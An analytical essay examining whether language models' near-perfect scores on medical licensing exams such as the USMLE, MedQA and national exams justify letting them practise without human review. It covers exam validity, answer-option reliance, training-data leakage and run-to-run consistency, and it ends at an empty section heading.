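# Whether passing professional exams qualifies language models to practise on their own

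## What a professional licence requires and how language models score on its exams

A professional licence is government permission to do work that the law forbids to everyone else, such as prescribing drugs or arguing a client's case in court. To get one, people in most licensed professions must pass a test of knowledge and meet other requirements. Since 2023 researchers have put the same kinds of questions to language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In medicine the models have improved from barely passing to answering about 97% of the questions correctly, and they also pass bar and accounting exams. Whether a model with such a score should be allowed to do a doctor's work unsupervised depends partly on what else a doctor's licence certifies.

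### What stands behind a physician's licence

In the United States, each state licenses physicians through a medical board, and the boards belong to the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB). According to FSMB's *About Physician Licensure*, the boards look closely at an applicant's medical degree, supervised training, exam results and fitness to practise.

The medical degree usually takes four years on top of a first degree, and by itself it permits very little. In most states, a graduate without a licence may not publicly claim to be a physician. After the degree comes residency, in which new doctors treat real patients under supervision. Every board requires at least one year of residency and some require two or three, while the full programmes last roughly three to seven years, depending on the specialty. Most residents work under a limited training permit, which 41 boards issue, according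 to FSMB's *Pathway to Medical Licensure in the U.S.* A resident from an American medical school has usually taken the first two of the national exam's three parts before graduating. New doctors who do well on these exams must therefore still train under supervision for at least a year before they can practise alone.

The licensing exam for holders of an MD is the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Step 1 concentrates on basic science and Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (CK) on clinical reasoning and patient management. Most candidates sit Step 3 during residency. According to USMLE's *Scores & Transcripts*, candidates usually need to answer about 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly to pass, though the exact share differs between Steps and between versions of the same Step. Official results for Step 2 CK and Step 3 use a separate three-digit scale, on which USMLE's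 *Score Reporting* gives the current minimums as 218 and 200 respectively. Step 1 candidates learn only whether they passed. The 60% pass mark used in many studies of language models is therefore an approximation. Many boards also limit the number of attempts, and often require more training before allowing another.

The rest of an application has little to do with medical knowledge. Applicants disclose their work history, any illness that might affect their practice, malpractice judgments and criminal convictions. Many boards run criminal background checks, and board staff verify each applicant's credentials and search a national data bank of disciplinary actions. If something looks inconsistent, the board may interview the applicant.

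Physicians must also renew their licence every one to three years, and nearly all states require them to show that they have continued their education. A table in *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, lists hospitals' controls on physicians alongside those of the state boards. A hospital decides which procedures a physician may perform there, reviews the outcomes and can suspend that permission. When someone complains, the state board can investigate, impose a fine, order retraining, or suspend or revoke the licence. Patients can also sue.

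That table accompanies a proposal by Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, to license AI systems much as states license clinicians. Early on, a system would take an exam made up of technical tests for each competence it is supposed to have. It would then go through a supervised pilot, which they liken to a residency.

### From a bare pass to 97%

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It answers a question by producing one fragment after another, each based on the question and what it has already written. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives its answer. Users had to ask earlier models for these steps, but developers now train models to produce them. Researchers typically test a model by submitting the text of a question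 with its answer options, asking for one letter and comparing that letter with the official answer key. Each submission, made in a fresh conversation, is called a run.

The first widely noticed result came from Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*. They took 376 sample questions from the exam's official website, removed those with pictures or graphs, and gave ChatGPT the rest. Two physicians graded the replies. On the questions in their original multiple-choice wording, ChatGPT scored 55.8% on Step 1, 59.1% on Step 2 CK and 61.3% on Step 3, which they described as at or near the passing threshold. Those percentages exclude replies the graders found indeterminate. If these count as failures, the Step 1 score drops to 36.1%, which is too low to call near the threshold.

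The exam's owners gave a different reason for doubt in a statement posted the day after the paper appeared (USMLE, 2023). They pointed out that practice questions do not cover the full exam, and that the studies had left out items with pictures, heart sounds and simulated clinical tasks. They called the evidence that AI could pass insufficient, but added that dramatic improvement would not surprise them.

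Scores improved quickly, and the longest record of that improvement uses MedQA, a public collection of exam-style questions whose standard American test set has 1,273 items. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, ran fourteen models on this test set in September 2026 and compared the results with older ones. A month later, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, reported the highest score in the table below.

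| Date | Model or comparison | MedQA score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Best model with task-specific training | 50.3% | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| 2022 | Codex (OpenAI) | 60.2% | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 86.1% | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 (Google) | 86.5% | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| September 2026 | Qwen 3.7 Plus (Alibaba) and GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 94.7% | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
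| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 96.9% | Freyer and colleagues |
| | Human pass mark | 60% | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| | Human expert | 87% | Nananukul and Kejriwal |

Most of the rise in scores happened between 2022 and 2023. Since then, the more striking change has been among the lowest-scoring models. All fourteen models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested cleared the human pass mark, and one small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines, Qwen 3.5 9B, reached 91.9%, well above GPT-4's score three years earlier. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) describes MedQA as near its ceiling and no longer able to distinguish between leading models. Scores on other question sets have risen less. On one that draws on Indian medical entrance exams, the best model in September 2026 scored 83.8%, against 90% for human experts.

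According to the owners' 2023 statement, MedQA's questions come from a test-preparation company with no connection to the USMLE. The exam's live questions are secret, so the closest public substitute is the official practice material. In *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner*, Florea, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 95.2% on that material across the three Steps. On comparable questions, medical students averaged 59.3% and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, averaged 90.4%, according to figures from Bicknell and colleagues cited in *Performance stability despite iteration*.

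Elsewhere researchers have been able to use the real exams. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four reasoning models scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from two years of Japan's national medical exam. In *Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination*, da Silva, Roeder and colleagues (2026) gave ten systems the 2026 Brazilian exam five times each. A Brazilian product called Charcot averaged 97.0% and GPT-5 averaged 94.3%. The lowest average was 73.7%, from GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model. These results make it hard to attribute the high scores to easy substitute questions.

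A score on Spain's exam has an unusually concrete meaning because the exam decides which graduates get which training posts. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) marked four freely downloadable models by the official rules, including penalties for wrong answers. The three larger models, which fit on a single workstation, would have placed between about 600th and 3,000th in the country, high enough to choose a supervised training post from more than 40 specialties.

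### Three ways to use a model that knows medicine

A model with such scores can do different jobs that require very different amounts of trust. One example is the case of a pregnant patient who needs an antibiotic for a urinary infection.

- As a reference source, the model answers a question from the doctor, for instance which antibiotics are safe in pregnancy. The doctor weighs the answer along with everything else and writes the prescription.
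- As the writer of a draft, the model reads the patient's record and prepares the prescription. Nothing happens until the doctor has checked and signed it.
- As the decision-maker, the model issues the prescription and the pharmacy fills it.

The last of these is autonomous practice, in which the model's decision takes effect without a qualified person approving it first. The draft depends on human review, in which a qualified person checks the model's output before it takes effect. Suppose the model picks a drug that could harm the fetus. A doctor using the model as a reference may notice that the answer conflicts with what they know, and a doctor reviewing a draft has a chance to stop it. In autonomous practice, the mistake reaches the patient unless a pharmacist happens to catch it.

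Some cases are hard to place on this list. A doctor who signs a model's drafts without reading them has in effect let the model decide. A company may describe its chatbot as a source of information, but if a patient at home asks whether chest pain can wait until Monday and stays in bed because of the answer, the patient has acted on advice that no qualified person has seen. When assessing risk, that use belongs with autonomous practice.

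All three uses are realistic possibilities. Bressman and colleagues note that language models already support diagnosis and treatment, and that a bill before the US Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI systems prescribe drugs without human sign-off. They thought independent practice might "still be a stretch", though Utah has since begun a trial of automated prescription renewals. Takahashi (2025) argues in *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* that models work best as an aid for confirming evidence-based decisions and should not operate autonomously.

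### The argument from exam scores

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues observe that exam accuracy is commonly used as evidence in favour of clinical use, then list what it leaves open. Takahashi reports that widely publicised scores near 100% have shaped how people compare models with doctors. Florea and colleagues say that GPT-5's average on the practice questions demonstrates "the model's readiness for high-stakes clinical reasoning tasks", although they also call the model an adjunct and recommend rigorous validation before deployment. Elizabeth Nolan Brown, writing in the magazine Reason in August 2026, draws a milder conclusion from tests in which models outperformed doctors at diagnosis. She says models could do more to assist if lawmakers let them.

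None of these writers defends the full journey from an exam score to autonomous practice. Spelled out, it would go like this:

1. A high score on a licensing exam measures competence in the profession.
2. The competence repeats. A model that handles a case correctly once will do so when the same case comes again.
3. The competence survives real cases, in which people leave out facts and nobody supplies a list of possible answers.
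4. Competence that survives real cases yields safe work, with few serious errors.
5. So human review is unnecessary, and the model may practise autonomously.

An exam is never the only basis for letting a human applicant practise alone. Before a physician works unsupervised, other doctors have watched that physician handle real patients for at least a year, which provides direct evidence on premises 2, 3 and 4. The board has also checked the physician's past, and it can still take the licence away. If a model has only an exam score, the whole case for letting it practise alone rests on that score.

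How much of the argument must hold depends on what the model is used for. If a doctor uses it to look something up, premise 1 matters most, since the doctor supplies the facts of the case and makes the decision. Drafting requires more of the model, but weaknesses under premises 2 to 4 may be tolerable if the reviewer reliably catches the resulting errors. For a model to practise on its own, every premise must hold.

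The argument also needs an unstated premise, that the harm review would prevent is too small to justify the time and delays involved. Doctors make mistakes, so "safe" in premise 4 cannot mean free of error. Review takes a professional's time, and where professionals are scarce, some patients may wait or get no care at all as a result. Someone could accept premises 1 to 4 and still want a doctor to check every prescription for a dangerous drug, while letting routine renewals through without review.

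The argument from exam scores to autonomy depends on every one of its premises, so it fails if any of them is false. Autonomy could still be justified on other grounds. A clinic could let a model work under supervision, count its errors and compare them with those of its doctors. If the model did well, the case for letting it work unsupervised would rest on that record, whatever its exam score.

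## Why an exam score says less about a model than about a person

The argument from exam scores assumes that a high score measures competence in the profession. There is decent evidence that it does for doctors, but that evidence does not automatically carry over to language models. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation or use of a test score, so it is a property of that interpretation or use rather than of the test itself. A spelling test shows a good deal about how well a child spells, but if the child has a dictionary open on the desk, the same answers mainly show that the child can use a dictionary.

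*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) applies two standard accounts of validity to language models. Samuel Messick identified two ways a score can mislead. The test may capture too little of the competence being tested, as a written exam does when the job includes examining patients. Or something unrelated to that competence, such as a clue in the wording of the options, may raise or lower the score. Michael Kane divided the use of a score into inferences that each need separate evidence: from the recorded answers to a score, from the score to how the candidate would do on other questions and other days, then to performance at work, and finally to a decision such as granting a licence. The first inference is easy for a language model, since a program compares a letter with the answer key.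 García-Hidalgo and colleagues consider the others uncertain or untested.

### What doctors' scores predict

Researchers have tested whether doctors' exam scores predict their later work by linking old results to records from years afterwards. In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (2007), Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues studied 3,424 physicians who took Canada's national exams in the 1990s and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, the medical authorities there had received 1,116 complaints about these physicians and, after investigating, judged 696 to be valid.

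The link between exam scores and complaints varied by part of the exam. Tamblyn and colleagues compared doctors whose scores were two standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between a candidate who beats 84% of the others and one who beats 16%. On the multiple-choice part, lower scorers had 25% more valid complaints per year of practice. The difference was 38% for communication with patients played by actors, and 51% for a written test of clinical decisions, which concentrates on the points in a case where a mistake could hurt the patient. Scores for history-taking and problem-solving with the same actors, however, were unrelated to complaints.

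The communication score also correlated very weakly with the multiple-choice score, at 0.10, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Noise partly explains the low figure, because examiners rated communication in only three or four cases. Even after a correction for noise, communication correlated at only 0.23 with the written exam as a whole.

Norcini and colleagues (2014), in *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care*, studied 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attack or heart failure, all under doctors who had trained abroad. After adjusting for how ill the patients were and for differences between doctors and hospitals, they found that each additional standard deviation on Step 2 CK, the clinical knowledge exam, corresponded to a 4% lower risk of death. USMLE's *New Study* (2023) publicised a later analysis of nearly 200,000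 stays, which put the reduction in the odds of death at about 5.5%. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed the same data to account for which patients shared a doctor or a hospital, and found a 6% reduction.

Since about 27 in every thousand of those patients died in hospital, a 6% reduction means one or two fewer deaths per thousand. Abulela and colleagues also estimate that differences between doctors account for about 5% of the variation in patients' likelihood of dying, and differences between hospitals for 12%. Their study came from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which holds the exam's data and has an interest in the result. The effect is small but in the direction a licensing authority would hope for, and the earlier study of foreign-trained doctors found a similar one.

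In Britain, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* (Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues, 2018) linked marks in five postgraduate exams to sanctions by the General Medical Council, which can warn, suspend or strike off a doctor. Doctors near the very bottom of the marks (the 2.5th percentile) were about 12 times as likely to be sanctioned as doctors near the very top. Both written and clinical exams predicted sanctions, but the clinical exams predicted them better. Exams predict performance during residency less consistently. The predictive value of the American exams varies with the specialty, according to the review *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance*.

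### What a human candidate brings along

It is a little odd that marks in a knowledge exam predict misconduct. Wakeford and colleagues suggest that mastering medicine and behaving in a trustworthy way draw on similar psychological processes. If they are right, a good mark partly results from something like conscientiousness, which the exam is not designed to measure but which also makes a doctor's work safer. A language model gets its medical knowledge by training on text, and its exam score does not show whether it has also acquired anything that works like conscientiousness.

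The 6% reduction in the odds of a patient dying, for each standard deviation in exam score, came from comparing people who had all graduated from medical school, trained under supervision and could examine patients in person. Nobody has measured how much the same extra knowledge helps without that training and access, so the figure can't simply be applied to a model. Applying it anyway would give a model that scored three standard deviations above the average doctor 17% lower odds of losing a patient, through three successive reductions of 6%.

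*Context Matching is not Reasoning* (Wen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that people struggle to retain facts, while models retain them very well but apply them less dependably. Examiners can reasonably assume that a person who has learned the facts can also apply them, but when a model sits an exam that mostly checks retention, it is being tested on what it is least likely to get wrong.

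Written exams leave out many of the skills a doctor needs. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) mentions taking a history, examining the patient, communicating uncertainty and deciding on incomplete information. Exams can also miss part of diagnosis itself, because a typical question has one best answer. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which Arya Rao and colleagues found that leading models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms, which a doctor has to do first.

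Some written exams are meant to test conduct. British doctors who apply for specialty training sit a paper on professional dilemmas. In half of the questions they rank possible actions from most to least appropriate, and in the other half they pick the best three from eight or more. In *Artificial Professionalism*, Ahmed, Mansoor and colleagues (2026) gave the official practice paper to the free versions of six chatbots in April 2026. The scores ran from 59% for Grok to 71% for Gemini. The chatbots averaged 80% on the pick-three questions and 57% on the ranking questions.

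The ranking score probably makes the models look worse than they are. Ahmed and colleagues gave a mark only for an option in exactly the right position, so a model that swapped two neighbours lost two marks, whereas the real exam gives partial credit. They also had no doctors' scores under the same marking, so it is hard to say whether the overall average of 66% is poor. And they cite an American test of professional judgement on which GPT-4, a much older model, matched the 92nd percentile of applicants. The results are therefore better evidence that a medical knowledge score doesn't show whether a chatbot has professional judgement than that chatbots lack it. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 66% of the marks on their test, while the version before it had answered 97% of the questions on Spain's medical exam correctly.

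### Four Spanish exams, question by question

The Spanish figure comes from García-Hidalgo and colleagues, who studied whether the questions that are hard for people are also hard for models. They used all 839 valid questions from Spain's January 2026 multiple-choice exams for training posts in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku), each with a neutral prompt and an "expert" prompt. Each of the resulting 12 configurations answered every question once.

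The best configuration, GPT-5.2 at high effort with the neutral prompt, answered 795 questions correctly, or 94.8%. It scored 99.5% in medicine, 97.1% in pharmacy, 92.4% in psychology and 90.5% in nursing. The weakest, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 85.2% overall. Average human candidates scored 65% in medicine and 56% in nursing.

For 828 of the questions, García-Hidalgo and colleagues could compare the share of human candidates who got the question right, out of those who answered it, with the share of the 12 configurations that did. They ranked the questions by difficulty for each group, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.40.

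That figure is hard to interpret on its own because the models got nearly everything right. All 12 configurations answered 668 of the questions correctly, so those questions can't be ranked by how difficult the models found them. For the same reason, even top human experts' results would correlate imperfectly with those of ordinary candidates. The researchers therefore simulated models that differ from people only in being better by the same amount on every question.

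In a simulation of this kind, the models' advantage multiplies the odds of a right answer by a constant. If that constant is 20, for example, the odds on a question that half of all people answer correctly rise from 1:1 to 20:1, so the models get it right 95% of the time. On a question that a fifth of people answer correctly, the odds rise from 1:4 to 5:1, or 83%. The models do better than people on both questions, but they still do worse on the one that is harder for people. García-Hidalgo and colleagues chose the advantage that reproduced the real models' average score and ran the simulation 2,000 times. The expected correlation was 0.63, and every run gave a correlation above 0.40.

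Much of the mismatch comes from questions that were hard for people but easy for models. All 12 configurations correctly answered 147 questions that fewer than half of the people got right, while the simulation predicted about 51 such questions. There were no questions that at least 80% of people got right and most configurations got wrong. The simulation predicts that too, so it isn't evidence of a difference between people and models, but it is relevant to anyone inclined to read the study as an exposé.

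A student who gets the hardest exam questions right will almost certainly manage the easier ones, and a doctor who can handle a rare metabolic disease can presumably handle a sore throat. Examiners could read a model's score the same way if the same questions were hard for models and people, but the Spanish data suggest that this is only loosely true, even among questions of a single format. There is less reason still to assume that a task outside the exam is easy for a model because doctors find it easy, although this is an extrapolation, since the study contains no clinical work. The 147 questions may depend on obscure facts that few candidates had memorised, but García-Hidalgo and colleagues did not establish why they were easy for the models.

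Always choosing the longest option would score 34.6% on these exams, against 25% for random guessing, so the questions contain clues that have nothing to do with medicine. After adjusting for difficulty, though, the models were not clearly more accurate on questions where such clues pointed to the right answer.

The 0.40 figure is somewhat uncertain because it comes from one run per configuration and from models made by only two companies. It falls to 0.31 if the panel contains only the GPT configurations. The simulation also rules out only a uniform advantage, which is one version of the idea that models are stronger candidates on the same scale.

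### What happens when the right answer disappears

Researchers can also test what lies behind a model's correct answers by changing the familiar pattern of a question while keeping the medicine the same. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked that this was the right choice, which left 68 questions. Six models answered both versions, with instructions to reason step by step.

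| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

A candidate can answer the original question by picking the most plausible option without being sure of it, but the altered question requires confidence that every remaining option is wrong. Bedi and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a model which reasons its way to the answer should do equally well on both versions because the clinical reasoning has not changed. Doctors would probably lose marks as well, though Bedi and colleagues did not test any. Wen and colleagues, who ran a similar experiment, acknowledge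 that merely adding a "none of the above" option would confuse human candidates too.

DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each answered 63 of the 68 original questions correctly. On the altered versions, DeepSeek-R1 got 57 right and Gemini 2.0 Flash got 40. The extra difficulty was the same for both models, so it doesn't easily explain the difference between them. A hospital choosing between them could not have predicted this difference from their identical exam scores. With so few questions, the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain, but a gap of 17 questions is large.

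Wen and colleagues took questions that their models had answered correctly and shuffled the options. The large models mostly still chose the right answer, but the small ones often did not, which suggests that the small models had memorised an answer without connecting it to the problem. When no option was correct, all eight models frequently chose one anyway.

Lasik and colleagues did this kind of thing on a much larger scale. They collected more than 38,000 questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians, and altered 68% of them in one of four ways:

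- They replaced the right option with "none of the answers is correct".
- Where the options were combinations of numbered statements, the model had to name the full set of true statements itself.
- Where an option read "answers C and D are correct", they deleted it, and the model had to mark both.
- They removed the options entirely, and another language model judged the free-text answer.

The best of the 21 models tested, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 77% on the original questions and 47% on the altered ones, excluding free-text questions. Its score fell 28 points in English and 31 in Polish. It scored 63% on the free-text questions.

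Part of the drop comes from the marking. A model that identifies four of five true statements scores nothing, and blind guessing scores 20% when one of five options is correct but very little when the answer is a set. Lasik and colleagues did not test the flagship commercial models, and they too had no human scores on the altered questions. A model can also do better on an altered exam for the wrong reason. A small medical model called MediPhi improved by almost 4 points on the altered Polish questions because it chose "none of the answers is correct" far too readily.

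### How exam questions get into training data

A model may also do well because its training data included the question or a similar one. Developers train models on text from the web, where exam authorities publish old papers and answer keys and people discuss the questions. Examiners return to the same topics, so a new question can closely resemble an old one. Developers also often train small models on the output of large ones, which may pass on memorised answers. A chatbot that can search the web might also find the answer key during the test. Ahmed and colleagues could not exclude this for the professional-dilemmas paper, whose answers have been public since 2023.

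When exam questions leak into a model's training data, its score on them is not good evidence of how it would do on other questions. A student who has memorised last year's paper can likewise get full marks on it and fail this year's. Developers disclose little about their training data, so outsiders rarely know whether a model has seen the questions. Wen and colleagues think that models have probably seen any publicly available clinical question set. García-Hidalgo and colleagues cite studies that put leakage as high as about 92%, and others in which scores fell when researchers reworded the questions. Their own exams dated from January 2026 and the answer keys came out later, but they do not rule out that the models had trained on similar material.

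Lasik and colleagues looked for signs of leakage in Polish graduation exams from 2015, 2020 and 2026. If the models had memorised old papers, these signs should have been much weaker in the 2026 exams, but they were not. The estimated levels of leakage also did not correspond to the size of the drops on altered questions. The check covered only exposure to the questions, not to the answers. Still, leakage seems unlikely to account for most of a 30-point drop. The models' reliance on the answer options, together with the stricter marking, is a better explanation.

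One remedy is to keep writing new questions. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that researchers can regenerate whenever they need a new version.

### Newer models avoid the traps

Results like these go out of date quickly. Bedi and colleagues ran their analysis in the spring of 2025, and the two reasoning models in it already coped best. The clearest sign of progress since then comes from a set of 100 trick questions, which Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. The habitual response to each question is wrong, and the models of the time did badly. In one question, a patient on blood thinners becomes less alert, which would normally call for a brain scan to look for bleeding. But this patient has anencephaly, which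 the question treats as the absence of a brain, so there can be no bleeding in the brain and the right answer is to gather more information.

The same group tried again with newer models in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, January 2026). The best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, averaged 75% over 15 runs, while five physicians averaged 66%. Opus and three other reasoning models, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, were statistically indistinguishable from the physicians. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, Opus was reliably right on 11 and reliably wrong on 5.

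This result is strong evidence against the claim that models only match patterns, especially since it comes from the people who designed the trick questions and had reported that models got them wrong. The comparison group was small, at five physicians, and leakage could have helped here too because the questions are now public. But the result agrees with what Bedi and colleagues found in the two reasoning models they tested.

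Other evidence suggests that the progress is uneven. *MediQAl*, a collection of French medical exam questions, separates questions that require several steps of reasoning from those that require only recall or understanding. On multiple-choice questions with one right answer, ordinary models scored 5.5 points lower on the reasoning questions, and reasoning models only 2.2 points lower. When there were no options to choose from, the gap was nearly as large for reasoning models (7.3 points) as for ordinary ones (7.8 points). Prem and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the trick questions, still wrote in November 2026 that models underperform in complex medical reasoning.

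The case against premise 1 does not depend on the claim that language models cannot reason flexibly about medicine, which is now a poor reason to dismiss their exam scores. A doctor's score gets much of its meaning from the training behind it and from studies linking such scores to patients' outcomes. A model's score would lack both even if the model reasoned as well as any doctor on paper.

### What a high or a low score is good for

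A high score is good evidence that a model has the knowledge the exam covers and can produce it in response to a clear question. That is a large part of what matters to a doctor who wants to look something up. Leakage may inflate the score, but the models' results on recent national exams make it implausible that they are only reciting. A high score still does not establish premise 1, which is about competence in the profession. It also does not help much in choosing between good models, as the pair that tied on 63 questions illustrates.

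A low score should usually disqualify a model if the job depends on the knowledge in the exam. Leaked questions, lucky guesses and clues in the options all push scores up, so a model that still fails probably does not know enough. The main exception is a failure caused by the format of the test. Lasik and colleagues noticed that an earlier version of the Polish test included a sample answer in its instructions, and that models tended to copy it. When they simplified the instructions and restricted what the models could output, the average score of a medical model called Meditron3-70B rose from 17% to 56%. The first score should have raised suspicion, because guessing on questions with five options would earn about 20%. Before rejecting a model on its score, a tester should at least try the questions in a second format.

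Nananukul and Kejriwal found that even a small model can easily reach the usual pass mark, so it now does little to screen out poor models. A hospital that wanted an exam to do this would have to raise the pass mark or alter the questions. Average scores on the altered Polish questions ranged from 5% to 47%.

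## Whether a reasoning model gives the same answer when asked again

Premise 2 of the argument from exam scores is that a model that handles a case correctly once will do so again when given the same case. A test that asks each question only once, such as the MedQA test on which GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.9%, cannot confirm this. Freyer and colleagues repeated the questions only for another kind of software, and they list the unknown variability of the language models' answers as a limitation of their study.

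Run-to-run consistency is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the identical question again. It differs from accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time. It also differs from how well a model handles altered questions, because the wording stays the same.

### Why identical questions get different answers

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software usually picks one by a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If a model would answer B 60% of the time and C 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, it would answer B about 79% of the time at 0.3 and, at least in theory, always at 0.

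A reasoning model makes many random word choices before it answers, and a different word early on can lead to different reasoning and a different final answer. Users can't always switch the randomness off. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) reports that OpenAI fixed the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, at 1 for o1, an early reasoning model.

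Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, measured the effect of temperature by asking freely downloadable models each question ten times. They counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine of the ten answers were the same. On a general-knowledge test, Llama-3-8B-instruct, a small Meta model, was consistent on 79% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3 but on only 50% at a temperature of 1. Its average accuracy fell only slightly, from 64.5% to 61.6%.

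Even at a temperature of 0, answers can differ, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounded result can depend on the order in which they add them. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different results when it adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. Real chips keep more digits, but they perform an enormous number of additions for every answer. When two possible next words are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can determine which one the model picks.

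Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that commercial services may add numbers in a different order for each request, depending on how busy the servers are and which hardware is used. They can't be certain, because the companies don't disclose how their systems work. In *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (2026), D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues ran small medical models on two computers they controlled, with random sampling switched off. The computers had different chips and software versions, and the answers differed between them by a statistically significant amount, while accuracy remained stable.

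Companies also change the models behind their products, sometimes without announcing it. Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 through its website for *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*. They could see the names of its two modes, but not a fixed version number or the temperature. Researchers who use a programming interface can have the same problem. The main tests in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used whichever version of a model was the latest and did not record which one had answered.

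The answers of a model that looks things up may also vary because the databases and search services it uses change. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) describes rerunning 423 biomedical research questions after five days, at a temperature of 0 and with live lookups. The outcome changed for 77 of them.

A clinic can measure how much random draws and rounding change a model's answers by asking the same question several times. Updates are harder to deal with, because the earlier measurements may not describe the new version. The clinic would have to repeat its tests after every update, which it could do only if the company announced each one.

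### Average accuracy and the all-runs-correct rate

Suppose a model answers question i of an exam correctly with probability pᵢ. Its average accuracy is the mean of pᵢ over all the questions. Its all-runs-correct rate is the share of questions it answers correctly in every one of k runs. If the runs are independent, the expected value of this rate is the mean of pᵢᵏ.

Two models with the same average accuracy can have very different all-runs-correct rates. If one model is always right on 95 of 100 questions and always wrong on the other 5, while another has a 95% chance of being right on each question, both average 95%. Over three runs, the first model's all-runs-correct rate is still 95%, but the second's expected rate is 0.95³, or about 86%. Over ten runs, the second's expected rate falls to about 60%. A real model that averages 95% will be somewhere between these two.

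Funk et al. (2024), in *ChatGPT's Response Consistency*, asked ChatGPT 450 medical exam questions three times each. GPT-4 averaged 85.7% and answered 77.8% of the questions correctly in all three rounds. GPT-3.5 averaged 57.7% and was right every time on 44.9%. If GPT-4 had been equally likely to fail on every question, it would have answered about 63% correctly in all three rounds, so its errors tended to recur on the same questions, though not always.

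A model can get the same total on a repeated exam while getting different questions right, so comparing totals does not show whether its answers stayed the same. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), models took a test on managing software projects five times, and their totals varied by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points. That study's totals alone cannot rule out larger changes on individual questions. In *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered questions about patients' records five times, and in one setup its average score stayed between 59.3 and 59.6 out of 100. Across the different setups, however, any two runs typically earned the same score on only 80% to 92% of the individual questions.

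If a model handles a patient's case only once, the patient's risk depends on how often the model gets that kind of case wrong, whether or not its mistakes are predictable. Consistency matters more to the people who decide whether to trust the model. If a model always gets a certain case wrong, every patient with that case is at risk, but a tester who tries the case once will find the error, and the clinic can then keep such cases away from the model. An occasional error may not show up until the model is in use. A model that gets a case wrong one time in ten will still pass three test runs in a row 73% of the time.

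### GPT-5.2 on a British physicians' exam

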